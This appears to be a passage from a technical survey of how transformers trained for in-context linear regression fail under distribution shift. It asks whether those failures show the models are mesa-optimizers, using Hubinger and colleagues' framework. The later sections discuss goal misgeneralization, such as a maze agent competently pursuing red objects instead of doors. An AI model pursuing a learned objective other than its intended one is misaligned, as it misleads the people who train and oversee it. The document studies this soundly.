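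Full transformers can also fail at the regression rule. Liu and colleagues also trained models on prompts with 45 to 100 examples and tested them on shorter ones. These models generalized less well than models trained on short prompts and tested on long ones. Performance deteriorated below 20 examples even without position encodings, so unfamiliar position vectors cannot be the cause there. The more likely reason is that training never required a prediction from so few examples. When examples are few and noisy, a good predictor has to rely more on what the training prompts had in common, such as the typical size of the weights and the usual amount of noise. A model that always had at least 45 examples had much less need to learn this.

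## Training on more varied inputs and tasks

Most of the models discussed so far were trained on a single input distribution, so their training did not reward good predictions on any other. They could be fragile because of this narrow training or because of their architecture, and varying the training data helps to separate the two causes. If a model still predicts poorly on covariances that were included in its training data, more variety of the same kind will not help, and the architecture is probably the limit.

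### One layer still stores one matrix

Zhang and colleagues trained a linear attention layer with a new covariance $\Lambda$ for every prompt. Each $\Lambda$ was diagonal, with independent, positive variances that have finite third moments. They prove that gradient flow again reaches a global minimum from a suitable start. The layer still predicts $x_q^\top A\,b$ with a single matrix, which is now

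$$A = \left(\mathbb{E}[\Gamma\Lambda^2]\right)^{-1}\mathbb{E}[\Lambda^2].$$

The averages run over the training covariances, and $\Gamma$ is computed from each one as before. On a long test prompt with covariance $\Lambda_{\text{new}}$, the layer estimates the weight vector as $A\Lambda_{\text{new}}w$. This estimate is correct only if $\Lambda_{\text{new}}$ is the inverse of $A$.

Their example uses variances $\lambda$ from an exponential distribution with mean 1, whose second and third moments are 2 and 6. With long training prompts, every diagonal entry of $A$ is then $2/6 = 1/3$, so the layer multiplies each true weight by $\lambda/3$. It recovers a third of the weight along a direction of average variance and doubles the weight along a direction with variance 6. Only a direction with variance 3 comes out right. Even with unlimited examples in the test prompt,

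$$\text{relative error} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\lambda\left(\frac{\lambda}{3} - 1\right)^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}[\lambda]} = \frac{6}{9} - \frac{4}{3} + 1 = \frac13.$$

A layer trained on the identity covariance would have an error of 3 on the same prompts. Training on random covariances reduces the error ninefold, mainly by making the layer overshoot less where the variance is large, but it cannot remove the rest. Using short training prompts, with 40 examples in 20 dimensions, raises the error on test prompts of unlimited length only from 0.33 to 0.35.

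The same calculation works for other distributions of $\lambda$, as long as it is the same in every direction. The remaining error is

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\lambda^2]^2}{\mathbb{E}[\lambda]\,\mathbb{E}[\lambda^3]},$$

which is zero only if $\lambda$ never varies. It also applies when all directions share one random scale. Suppose half of the training prompts have covariance $I$ and the other half have inputs twice as large, so that $\lambda$ is 1 or 4. The best multiplier is then 0.26. The relative error is 0.002 on the large inputs but 0.55 on the ordinary ones, because errors on large inputs cost more in training. Both scales were common in training, so the failure on ordinary inputs comes from the architecture.

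Full transformers do not have this limit, and the GPT-2-type models that Zhang and colleagues trained on random covariances did improve on larger inputs.

### Randomly rotated covariances

Deeper linear models can make better use of varied training. Bordelon and colleagues gave every prompt a covariance with the same eigenvalues but a new random orientation, and rotated the distribution of the weight vectors in the same way. In the model whose layers share one matrix, training from zero then produces a multiple of the identity, $\gamma I$, because no direction is special on average. The model therefore runs plain gradient descent with one fixed step size for all directions, whereas training on a single covariance had given it a preconditioner.

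When the orientation of the covariance is random, the model cannot store an inverse covariance matrix that gives the answer in one step, so it needs more layers even when the prompt contains unlimited examples. If the eigenvalues follow a power law, the error falls only as a power of the number of layers. Bordelon and colleagues also found that depth helped softmax attention models on this kind of data.

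Training on rotated covariances should completely fix the failure on rotated inputs. The error of plain gradient descent depends on the eigenvalues of the test covariance but not its orientation, at least when weight vectors are equally likely in every direction. However, rotation leaves the eigenvalues unchanged, so the model never trains on inputs whose variance in any direction exceeds the largest eigenvalue, and training doesn't favor a step size small enough for them.

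The effect on rescaled inputs can even be harmful. For example, with 12 layers, long prompts in two dimensions, standard normal weight vectors and eigenvalues of 4 and $\frac14$, the best step size is about 0.43. A smaller step would be safer along the strong direction but would leave more of the weight along the weak direction unlearned. The table compares the resulting model with one trained only on $\operatorname{diag}(4, \frac14)$.

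| Test inputs | Relative error, one training covariance | Relative error, random orientations | Least squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0 | 0.004 | 0 |
| Rotated by 90 degrees | about 10²⁸ | 0.004 | 0 |
| Multiplied by 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Multiplied by 1.2 | about 10⁻⁹ | 7,000 | 0 |
| Multiplied by 1.5 | 210 | about 10¹¹ | 0 |

The model trained on random orientations starts to diverge when the inputs are 8% larger, while the other model doesn't diverge until they are 41% larger. Bordelon and colleagues approximate the best step size as 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue, which would give both models the same limit. The exact best step size in this example is higher because a larger step speeds up learning along the weak direction.

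They describe the learned rule as a general-purpose algorithm. It works for every orientation, but its step size still depends on the training eigenvalues.

Giving each layer its own matrix does not change the result if all the layers start out equal, because gradient flow then keeps them equal. That solution is fragile, though. For two layers with step sizes $\eta + \epsilon$ and $\eta - \epsilon$, the remaining error along a direction with variance $\lambda$ is

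$$(1 - \eta\lambda)^2 - \epsilon^2\lambda^2.$$

At the best shared step size, a small difference $\epsilon$ between the layers' step sizes always lowers the loss, unless the loss is already zero. Training that starts from slightly unequal layers should therefore move towards different step sizes, as in the earlier example of a model trained on covariances $I$ and $4I$. Such a model can have zero training error and still fail on larger inputs.

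### Weight vectors from several subspaces

Varying the weight vectors has a different effect from varying the inputs. Kwon and colleagues used low-rank covariances to confine the weight vectors to subspaces. When they trained the layer on one subspace, its error grew with the angle between that subspace and the test subspace. But training on weight vectors drawn from a union of several subspaces let the layer generalize to all the angles between them, including regions that contained no training weight vectors.

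For linear attention, this happens because the prediction is linear in $w$. If the inputs are standard normal and the prompt is long, $b$ is close to $w$, so the layer predicts approximately $x_q^\top A w$. Zero training error then requires $Aw = w$ for every training weight vector. If this equation holds for two vectors, it also holds for all their linear combinations. For example, if the layer reaches zero error on training weight vectors that each lie along the first or second axis, it is also correct for $w = (1,1)$, which never occurred in training.

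By the same argument, the result covers only the combined span of the training subspaces. A weight vector with a component outside that span can still cause an error. Separate subspaces are not essential, because a normal distribution with the same second moments as their union would produce the same layer. The layer's squared error is quadratic in $w$, so its average loss depends on the training weight vectors only through $\mathbb{E}[ww^\top]$. The single normal distribution in Kwon and colleagues' comparison fails because its covariance covers too few directions.

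Kwon and colleagues report that their results also hold for GPT-2-type models, and extend the experiments to nonlinear functions. The GPT-2 result is more surprising because a nonlinear model could first work out which subspace the weight vector comes from and then estimate only the few weights that vary there. This approach would need fewer examples in training but would fail on weight vectors between the subspaces.

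Training on inputs from several subspaces is less effective for a linear attention layer. Suppose that all the inputs in a training prompt lie on the first axis or all lie on the second. Training then determines the two diagonal entries of $A$, but the off-diagonal entries never affect a prediction. If the test inputs lie along the diagonal with variance 1, the layer multiplies the right answer by

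$$1 + \tfrac12(A_{12} + A_{21}).$$

The result depends on entries that training did not constrain, so covering both axes in separate prompts is not enough unless those entries happen to start at values that cancel. A training prompt whose inputs vary along both axes at once would constrain them. Variety that helps with new weight vectors may therefore not help with new inputs, such as the orthogonal inputs of Hill and colleagues.

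### Weight vectors from part of a sphere

In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) varied the weight vectors continuously. They trained 10-layer GPT-2-type transformers on standard normal inputs in 10 dimensions, with up to 50 examples per prompt. The weight vectors had length 1 and came from a spherical cap, the set of vectors within an angle $\phi$ of a fixed vector $v$. The training angle ranged from 15 degrees to 180 degrees, where the cap covers the whole sphere. They tested the models on weight vectors from narrow bands at different angles from $v$.

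Models trained with $\phi$ below about 120 degrees did well only inside their cap, although those trained with $\phi$ of at least 45 degrees had some success outside it. When the training $\phi$ was above about 120 degrees, the error was low and nearly the same for every test angle. Adding label noise with variance 0.25 moved this transition to about 135 degrees.

Caps of these angles cover much of the sphere. In 10 dimensions most vectors are nearly perpendicular to $v$, so a cap of 45 degrees covers less than 1% of the sphere, while one of 120 degrees covers 94% and one of 135 degrees covers 99%. But the share covered cannot be the whole explanation, because the transition stayed near 120 degrees in three dimensions, where a cap of that angle covers 75%. It also stayed there in models with two or three layers.

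For a test weight vector at 175 degrees from $v$, the opposite vector lies only 5 degrees from $v$, inside every training cap. Least squares, gradient descent from zero and Newton's iteration all reverse their predictions when every label changes sign, so with symmetric inputs each would be equally accurate for both vectors. The models trained on caps below 120 degrees failed on the test vector, so they lacked this symmetry and had learned something more specialized.

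A single linear attention layer does have this symmetry, and even a narrow cap spans the whole space. With long enough prompts and training, it could learn the correct $A$ from any cap with a positive angle. The full transformer can use the narrow range of weight vectors to improve its predictions in training, which makes it more likely to fail outside that range.

Inside a narrow cap, this specialization made the transformer more accurate than least squares when the prompt had few examples. Above the transition, its accuracy resembled that of least squares, except that its error did not reach zero after 10 examples. Early in training, the model with a 45-degree cap performed like one given only the component of each input along $v$, and it learned to use the other directions later.

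Goddard and colleagues also compared the transformers with the Bayes predictor for each training cap, which is the optimal predictor for that training distribution. When the true weight vector lies outside the cap, they take the Bayes predictor's best estimate to be the nearest vector inside it. For a cap of 120 degrees and a test vector at 175 degrees, this estimate has a relative error of 0.85, far above the transformer's error. The transformer generalized because it did not learn the Bayes predictor, so lower training loss would not necessarily have improved its predictions outside the cap.

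Models trained on a wide cap also need enough distinct weight vectors to generalize. Goddard and colleagues trained 480 models, varying the number of distinct weight vectors from 4 to 2,048 and the angle of the cap. Models trained on few weight vectors fitted those but failed on others, even inside the cap. Models trained on many weight vectors from a narrow cap generalized only within it. Generalizing to the opposite side of the sphere required many weight vectors and a wide cap, though more vectors could partly make up for a smaller angle.

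Other changes gave mixed results. Models trained with caps of at least 45 degrees also did well on shorter weight vectors, although squared error tends to be lower when the answers are small. When Goddard and colleagues drew the inputs from a cap and the weight vectors from the whole sphere, they saw a noisier transition near 105 degrees. This is their most direct evidence that varied inputs help with covariate shift, but all the inputs had length 1, so the test didn't cover rescaled inputs.

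### Guarantees for mixtures of tasks

Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025) prove in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* that training on a mixture of regression tasks can protect against some shifts. Their tasks are general nonlinear functions with different degrees of smoothness, not linear regression specifically. The test tasks share one degree of smoothness, and their distribution $\mu$ may differ from the training distribution $\pi$.

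Their argument compares the transformer with the Bayes predictor for $\pi$. If the true functions stay between $-R$ and $R$ and the transformer's predictions are clipped to that range, then

$$\text{test error} \le 4R\sqrt{\left(1 + \chi^2(\mu,\pi)\right)\varepsilon} + 2\,(\text{error of the Bayes predictor on } \mu).$$

Errors are squared distances from the true function, and $\varepsilon$ is how much the transformer's average error on the training distribution exceeds the Bayes predictor's. The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2(\mu,\pi)$ measures how much more common some tasks are in testing than in training. For example, suppose the test tasks all come from a region that holds 1% of the training distribution, and their relative frequencies within that region are the same as in training. Then $1 + \chi^2$ is 100, and the first term becomes ten times as large. Using a larger transformer and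 more training data can offset this by reducing $\varepsilon$.

The second term is small for every task in the training mixture if the prompt is long enough. For functions of smoothness $\beta$ in $d$ dimensions, the error falls with the number of examples $n$ at least as fast as

$$n^{-2\beta/(2\beta + d)}.$$

No method can improve on this rate, even one given the smoothness and the test distribution in advance. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for functions that depend on only a few combinations of the inputs. In simulations with a 24-layer GPT-2-type model, errors stayed similar with and without a shift.

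The guarantee assumes a sufficiently large transformer that minimizes the training loss over enough tasks, but it does not show that ordinary training finds this minimum. The required size and number of tasks also grow with the permitted shift. Most importantly for covariate shift, all tasks in these theorems share the same input distribution. A test task with a different input covariance would have had zero probability in training, so the divergence would be infinite and the bound useless.

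The inequality could apply to a training mixture with many input distributions, but Ma and colleagues' convergence rates do not cover that case. Ma and colleagues also list test tasks outside the training support as a reason for further fine-tuning. Goddard and colleagues' transformers succeeded on such tasks, so this theory does not explain their success.

### Covering a range of scales

A model trained on inputs at a range of scales may not learn a rule that holds at other scales. For example, a 12-layer linear model that runs gradient descent with a step size of 0.2 has a relative error of $(1 - 0.2s^2)^{24}$ on long prompts whose inputs have covariance $s^2 I$.

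| Input scale s | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative error | 0.29 | 0.005 | about 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.005 | 7,500 | about 10⁸ |

The error is at most 0.005 at every scale from 1 to 3, but the predictions diverge just above 3. If training used only scales 1 and 3, the model would also pass a test at scale 2, which it had never seen. This is generalization, but it depends on the new scale lying between the training scales.

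A full transformer might instead use layer normalization to adapt to the scale of each prompt, but a well-chosen fixed step size could also give low error on the training scales. A better test would be to train on scales from 1 to 3, for example, and then measure the relative error at 4 and 6, with a control that enlarges only the labels.

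## What the failures show about the learned algorithm and its objective

In 2022, von Oswald and colleagues concluded that trained transformers become mesa-optimizers, because their models appeared to fit each prompt by gradient descent. The failures on shifted inputs look like evidence against this claim, but whether they are depends on what counts as an optimizer and on how gradient descent itself would behave on the same inputs.

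### Mesa-optimizers and their objectives

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced the term "mesa-optimizer" in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through candidates for ones that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. An ordinary training algorithm fits this definition, since it searches for network weights with a low loss. They call it the base optimizer, and its loss the base objective. If the trained network runs a search of its own, it is a mesa-optimizer, and the objective it uses in that search is its mesa-objective.

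Good results alone don't make a system an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it does not search for a way to do so. An observer can always find some objective for which a system's outputs are optimal. Hubinger and colleagues call an objective inferred from outputs a behavioral objective, and distinguish it from the mesa-objective, which depends on the system's internal workings.

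For in-context regression, the base objective is the squared error on the query, averaged over training prompts. The proposed mesa-objective is $L(v)$, the squared error on the examples in a single prompt. The search runs over weight vectors $v$ while the transformer's weights stay fixed. These objectives differ even in a model that works perfectly. With noisy labels, for example, a good model should not fully minimize $L(v)$, because ridge regression predicts the query better.

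The 2022 claim rested mainly on small linear attention models, and its proponents expected it to explain only part of in-context learning in general. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, extended it to transformers trained to predict the next item in a sequence. The sequences came from simulated dynamical systems. In the simplest systems, each state $s_{t+1}$ depends linearly on the state before it, so a model can predict the next state by fitting a matrix $\Phi$ to the sequence so far. The proposed mesa-objective is

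$$L_t(\Phi) = \tfrac12 \sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} \lVert s_{t'+1} - \Phi s_{t'} \rVert^2.$$

A single layer of linear attention again learned one gradient step almost exactly. The evidence for six layers was less direct. In their 2023 paper, von Oswald and colleagues compressed the trained network from 3,200 numbers per attention head to 16, but found the resulting formula difficult to interpret as mesa-optimization. They therefore used linear probes, which are linear models that estimate a quantity from a layer's vectors. In deeper layers, the probes more accurately estimated both the next state and the current state multiplied by the inverse matrix that regularized least squares would use. Standard transformers with softmax and MLPs showed the same pattern.

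The probe for the next state would succeed on any network that improves its prediction from layer to layer. The probe for the transformed current state is more specific, because least squares requires that quantity and many other prediction rules do not. But a probe can succeed whenever the vectors contain a quantity, even if the network does not use it.

### The argument from failure

The case against mesa-optimization runs as follows:

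1. On prompts like those in training, the model's predictions match those of a known algorithm.
2. That algorithm stays accurate under some shift.
3. The model does not.
4. So the model does not run that algorithm.
5. So the model is not an optimizer, or it optimizes something other than the prompt's squared error.

A model that ran the algorithm on every prompt would be as accurate as the algorithm on every prompt. So if the model fails under a shift that the algorithm survives, it does not run the algorithm, whether or not the two matched in training. Likewise, a model that stays accurate where the algorithm breaks down does not run it. The first argument's weak point is its assumption that the algorithm survives the shift, which is true for some algorithms and shifts but not for others. In the table, gradient descent starts at zero, and both iterative methods use constants that suit standard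 normal training inputs.

| Test prompts | Least squares | Plain gradient descent, fixed step | Newton's iteration, fixed α | Full transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs three times as large | Accurate | Diverges | Diverges | Lose accuracy |
| Examples from a single orthant | Accurate | Diverges | Diverges | Stay fairly accurate |
| Inputs orthogonal to the training subspace | Accurate | As in training | As in training | Fail |
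| Labels ten times as large | Accurate | As in training | As in training | Lose accuracy |

Least squares is accurate in every row, so each of the transformers' failures shows that they do not run it on all prompts. The tests support no stronger conclusion. Zhang and colleagues were right to reject least squares as the algorithm that full transformers run.

A model that fails under covariate shift could still run something very close to least squares on familiar prompts, just as a pocket calculator multiplies small numbers correctly but gives wrong answers when a product is too large for its display. A transformer may also represent a prompt incorrectly before it applies any rule, as can happen when position encodings are untrained.

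### Replies on behalf of gradient descent

Gradient descent with a fixed step size also fails on larger inputs, and the trained linear attention layer in the 2022 experiments failed by the same amount. Enlarging the inputs therefore tests whether the step size adapts to the prompt, but the result is little evidence of whether the model takes gradient steps.

The transformer's failure in the orthogonal subspace is harder to reconcile with gradient descent. Hill and colleagues include a gradient descent baseline that starts from a random normal weight vector and uses the same step size in every direction. This algorithm has the same expected error in the training subspace and the orthogonal one, so the transformer's failure is evidence that it did not learn this algorithm. The failure is still consistent with gradient descent that uses a learned preconditioner, because the preconditioner's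 entries can take any value in directions that training never used.

Hill and colleagues are right that least squares and plain gradient descent cannot explain how transformers generalize. They conclude the same about similar rules, but that conclusion is too broad for rules with constants learned in training.

Larger labels are a more general test, because gradient descent from zero is insensitive to them whatever its step size or preconditioner. Full transformers are sensitive to them, so they do not run any of these versions of gradient descent exactly.

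The evidence for gradient descent also has limits. One layer of linear attention matches gradient descent partly because of its architecture. Once the unneeded weights are zero, the layer's weight vector $Ab$ is a preconditioned gradient step from zero for any matrix $A$. The informative finding is that training makes $A$ positive definite and close to the inverse of the training covariance. A positive definite $A$ guarantees that a small enough step lowers the prompt's squared error.

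Von Oswald and colleagues (2022) compared how each method's prediction changes with the query. If two predictors are linear in the query, a cosine similarity of 1 between these sensitivities means that they agree up to a scale factor. For deeper models, with two or five layers, plain gradient descent did not reach 1. GD++, a more flexible algorithm, came much closer, but they had tuned its constants to match the transformer. A family of algorithms with ten adjustable constants can imitate many networks, so this match is weaker evidence than one predicted in advance.

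The 2023 paper partly avoids this problem by tuning the comparison algorithm for its own best performance. With $k$ steps, the tuned algorithm had almost the same error as a transformer with $k$ attention layers. This test is fairer, but it compares average errors, and two algorithms can have the same average error while making different predictions. Even identical predictions would show only which function the network computes, not the steps it uses to compute it.

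### Newton-like methods

Fu and colleagues base their case for Newton's iteration on how fast transformers improve from layer to layer. A single layer sometimes made as much progress as hundreds of gradient descent steps. The transformers also performed well on inputs whose variance differed greatly between directions, on which gradient descent converges slowly. LSTMs, an older type of sequence network, did not improve from layer to layer.

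This is good evidence about the speed of convergence on familiar prompts, but it is less helpful for explaining failures, because Fu and colleagues drew training and test prompts from the same distribution. One of their two similarity measures would also miss a failure on rescaled inputs, because it compares the directions of two methods' weight vectors and ignores their lengths. For example, one layer of linear attention makes every weight nine times too large when its inputs triple, but it would still get a perfect similarity score against least squares, despite a relative error of 64.

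The transformers' errors rise gradually on rescaled inputs, which is evidence against their using Newton's iteration with a fixed $\alpha$. Fu and colleagues define $\alpha$ from the prompt's second-moment matrix. Rescaling the inputs then leaves the result unchanged, so this version would handle inputs three times as large, but the transformers fail on them.

Known constructions don't explain the trained network's speed of about three Newton rounds per middle layer. Giannou and colleagues' construction uses two linear attention layers per round, and Fu and colleagues' uses one transformer layer. Fu and colleagues also acknowledge later work in which a variant of gradient descent implicitly approximates the inverse matrix and converges as fast as Newton's iteration, so fast convergence doesn't rule out every form of gradient descent.

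The candidate iterative methods would all approach the same minimum of the squared error on the prompt. A network that computed least squares directly from a formula would reach this minimum without search, so it would not be an optimizer by Hubinger and colleagues' definition. Showing whether a transformer runs least squares therefore does not settle whether it is a mesa-optimizer.

### Fitting functions from the training class

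Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, give a higher-level account of what transformers learn, in which the model selects a function from the class it saw in training and fits it to the prompt as if by gradient descent. They trained GPT-2 models on linear functions, quadratic functions or small neural networks, and tested each model on all three. For comparison, they used gradient descent to fit a function from the training class to the test prompt's examples.

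On test functions from a new class, the transformer's error approached that of the comparison model as the prompt grew. A transformer trained on linear functions did about as well on quadratic data as a linear fit does. Its error also had a peak at 20 examples, which equals the number of input dimensions. Least squares has the same peak when the labels are noisy, and the part of a quadratic function that no linear function can fit acts much like noise.

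These results support the idea that the model fits a function from its training class. They are weaker evidence that it does so by gradient descent, because gradient descent run to convergence from zero gives the same linear fit as least squares or Newton's iteration. The idea that the model fits a function from its training class also can't explain the failures under covariate shift. Tripling the size of the inputs leaves the function linear, so a model that reliably fitted linear functions would still predict accurately.

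Wang and colleagues found a similar preference for familiar tasks in the language model Llama-3-8B. Each example in the prompt paired a word with an answer, such as its antonym or translation, spelled backwards. The model reversed the query word itself more often than it gave the reversed answer. The researchers attribute this to word reversal being the more common task.

Language prompts may also involve much less learning than regression prompts. When a prompt lists countries with their capitals, the examples mostly indicate which question to answer, since the model already learned the capitals in training. A regression model must estimate a new weight vector from every prompt, because it was trained on exactly this task. Evidence that regression models use gradient descent is therefore weak evidence that language models do.

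### What the ideal predictor would do

A model can fail on new data because it has learned the regularities of its training data too well, as Hill and colleagues' model did when trained on weight vectors from a subspace.

Cao, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Robust In-Context Regression under Distributional Uncertainty*, found that transformers can benefit from such regularities. When the regression weights came from an exponential distribution, and so were always positive, the transformer beat least squares and ridge regression on prompts of up to about 30 examples. When the weight vector was equally likely to point in any direction, the transformer performed about the same as least squares. If the labels are clean and there are fewer examples than dimensions, knowing only that the exponential weights average 1 halves the expected error of least squares. Cao and colleagues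 suggest that the transformer infers the distribution of the weights from the prompt, but a model trained on such weights could also have stored this information during training.

Overfitting to regularities of this kind can't explain failures under covariate shift when $w$ is standard normal and the labels are clean. Once the inputs and labels are known, the remaining uncertainty about $w$ is normal with mean $S^{+}b$, so the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is

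$$\mathbb{E}[w \cdot x_q \mid X, y, x_q] = x_q^\top S^{+} b.$$

The ideal predictor is least squares for any input covariance, so a model that had learned it exactly would not fail under covariate shift.

Normally distributed inputs can take any value, so in principle the training loss penalizes errors at every input scale. The failure must therefore come from imperfect approximation. In practice, some prompts are too rare to affect training.

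Prompts with tripled inputs in 20 dimensions are extremely unlikely under the training distribution. A standard normal input has an average squared length of 20, so an input three times the usual length has a squared length of 180. The chance of drawing one at least that long is about $10^{-27}$. Garg and colleagues' training used at most 1.3 billion inputs, and the longest of them was probably only about twice the usual length. A test prompt with 40 examples and a query has 41 inputs. The chance that their combined squared length reaches nine times its average is about $10^{-1036}$, so the model's predictions on such prompts have almost no effect on the training loss.

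How badly a model fails depends on its architecture and the course of its training, as well as on how rare the prompts were in training. The chance that all 40 examples in a training prompt come from the same orthant is about $10^{-235}$, so Garg and colleagues' model never saw such a prompt in training. Yet its error on these prompts was only 0.004.

Hill and colleagues' orthogonal inputs could not have appeared in training, so more training prompts of the same kind would not help. In Garg and colleagues' set-up, larger inputs were only rare, so more prompts could in principle cover them eventually.

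### One predictor, two objectives

The single layer of linear attention shows why predictions alone do not settle which objective a model has. After training, its weight vector is $\Gamma^{-1}b$, where $\Gamma$ depends only on the training distribution. Up to a constant, the prompt's squared error is

$$L(v) = \tfrac12 v^\top S v - v^\top b.$$

The gradient of $L$ at zero is $-b$, so $\Gamma^{-1}b$ is one preconditioned gradient step on $L$. Now consider a different function, with $\Gamma$ in place of $S$:

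$$Q(v) = \tfrac12 v^\top \Gamma v - v^\top \Big(\tfrac1M \sum_i y_i x_i\Big).$$

The sum in brackets is $b$. Setting the gradient $\Gamma v - b$ to zero gives $v = \Gamma^{-1}b$, and since $\Gamma$ is positive definite, this is the only minimum. The layer therefore takes a single rough step towards minimizing $L$ and also minimizes $Q$ exactly. This equivalence follows from the formula for the trained layer, not from experiments on what the layer represents.

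The two objectives can differ sharply, as they do for a layer with $\Gamma = I$ on the earlier prompt, which has inputs $(2, \frac12)$ and $(-2, \frac12)$ and true weights $(1, 1)$. The table includes the constant in $L$ so that a perfect fit scores zero.

| Weight vector | L, the prompt's squared error | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 2.1 | 0 |
| (1, 1), from least squares | 0 | −3.25 |
| (4, ¼), from the layer | 18.1 | −8.0 |

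The layer fails badly if its objective is $L$, since its answer has more than eight times the error of not fitting anything, but it finds the best possible answer if its objective is $Q$. Testing the layer's predictions can't show which objective is the right description, because $\Gamma^{-1}b$ fits both on every prompt.

When $\Gamma = I$, minimizing $Q$ keeps $v$ short while making $v^\top b$ large, where $v^\top b$ is the average product of the labels and the predictions $v \cdot x_i$. On training prompts, this gives nearly the same weights as minimizing squared error, because the inputs have roughly equal variance in every direction.

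The layer's computation is no reason to choose either objective. The layer multiplies $b$ by a stored matrix, without comparing candidate weight vectors or computing $L$ or $Q$. On a strict reading of Hubinger and colleagues' definition, it is not an optimizer, and $L$ and $Q$ are both only behavioral objectives. A looser reading would count a gradient step as part of a search. Hubinger and colleagues say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for the coherent objectives that concern them.

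Deeper models provide some evidence about the objective that a one-layer model cannot. Each gradient step exactly minimizes a simple approximation to its objective, and for the first step on $L$ that approximation is $Q$. Repeated steps converge to the minimum of $L$ if they are not too large. On long prompts with inputs half the usual size, one layer estimates each weight at only a quarter of its true value, which minimizes $Q$. In the simplified deeper model of Bordelon and colleagues, the estimate approaches the true weights as layers are added.

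$L$ is the better description of these models because it accounts for all depths with a single objective, although one can still construct a separate objective for each depth that the model minimizes exactly. On much larger inputs, the same models diverge because their steps are too large to minimize $L$.

### Poor optimization and a different objective

Hubinger and colleagues worry mainly about models that stay competent while pursuing the wrong objective. They imagine an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It could learn to look for doors or for red objects, and nothing in training would distinguish the two. In a new maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent that had learned to look for red would navigate skillfully to the wrong place. Later researchers call this goal misgeneralization. If the agent bumped into walls instead, its capabilities would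 have failed, and its behavior would reveal little about its goal.

Most of the regression failures resemble the agent that bumps into walls. In Naim and colleagues' models, predictions on large inputs settled at the same limits whatever the examples were, so the models were not fitting the prompt to any objective. Garg and colleagues' models, trained with different random seeds, performed alike in training but very differently on rescaled inputs. We would expect this if training did little to determine how the models behave on such inputs, although different seeds could also lead to different objectives.

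To show that a transformer competently optimizes another objective, an experimenter would have to specify that objective before looking at the failures. The objective should agree with the prompt's squared error on training prompts and disagree with it on the test prompts. The model's predictions should then match the objective's minimum on each test prompt, and come closer to it as models get deeper or train for longer. Different objectives can share a minimum, so the experimenter would also need evidence from inside the network. For example, they could alter the vectors that seem to encode the objective and check whether the predictions move to the new minimum.

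Hill and colleagues ran one test of this kind when they compared the transformer with least squares on projected inputs, and the two methods' errors did not match. Their experiment with restricted weight vectors allows a similar test. A model trained on weight vectors from a 10-dimensional subspace might minimize the squared error over that subspace only. Given 40 examples and a true weight vector orthogonal to the subspace, such a model would have a relative error of about 1.34 and its implicit weight vector would stay inside the subspace, whereas a model whose computation had broken down could have almost any error.

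One result in the 2023 paper comes closer to showing a different objective. Von Oswald and colleagues gave regression prompts, in which inputs and labels alternate, to a seven-layer transformer trained on dynamical systems. Each item in its training sequences depended on the one before it, and the network had learned to pair every item with its predecessor. On regression prompts, this correctly pairs each label with its input, but it also pairs each new input with the previous, unrelated label. A prompt with $n$ examples contains $n - 1$ of these false pairs.

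The model's error fell as examples were added, apart from a brief rise near the start of the prompt, but it stayed above the best achievable level. Least squares fitted to all consecutive pairs, including the false ones, produced a similar error curve with the same early rise. This suggests that the failure is systematic and results from an objective that suits the training sequences but not the new prompts. The comparison covers only error curves, not individual predictions, so it does not prove that the network minimizes this objective. But when von Oswald and colleagues added specially trained items to the prompt to counter the false pairs, the predictions improved, as expected if the pairing was the cause.
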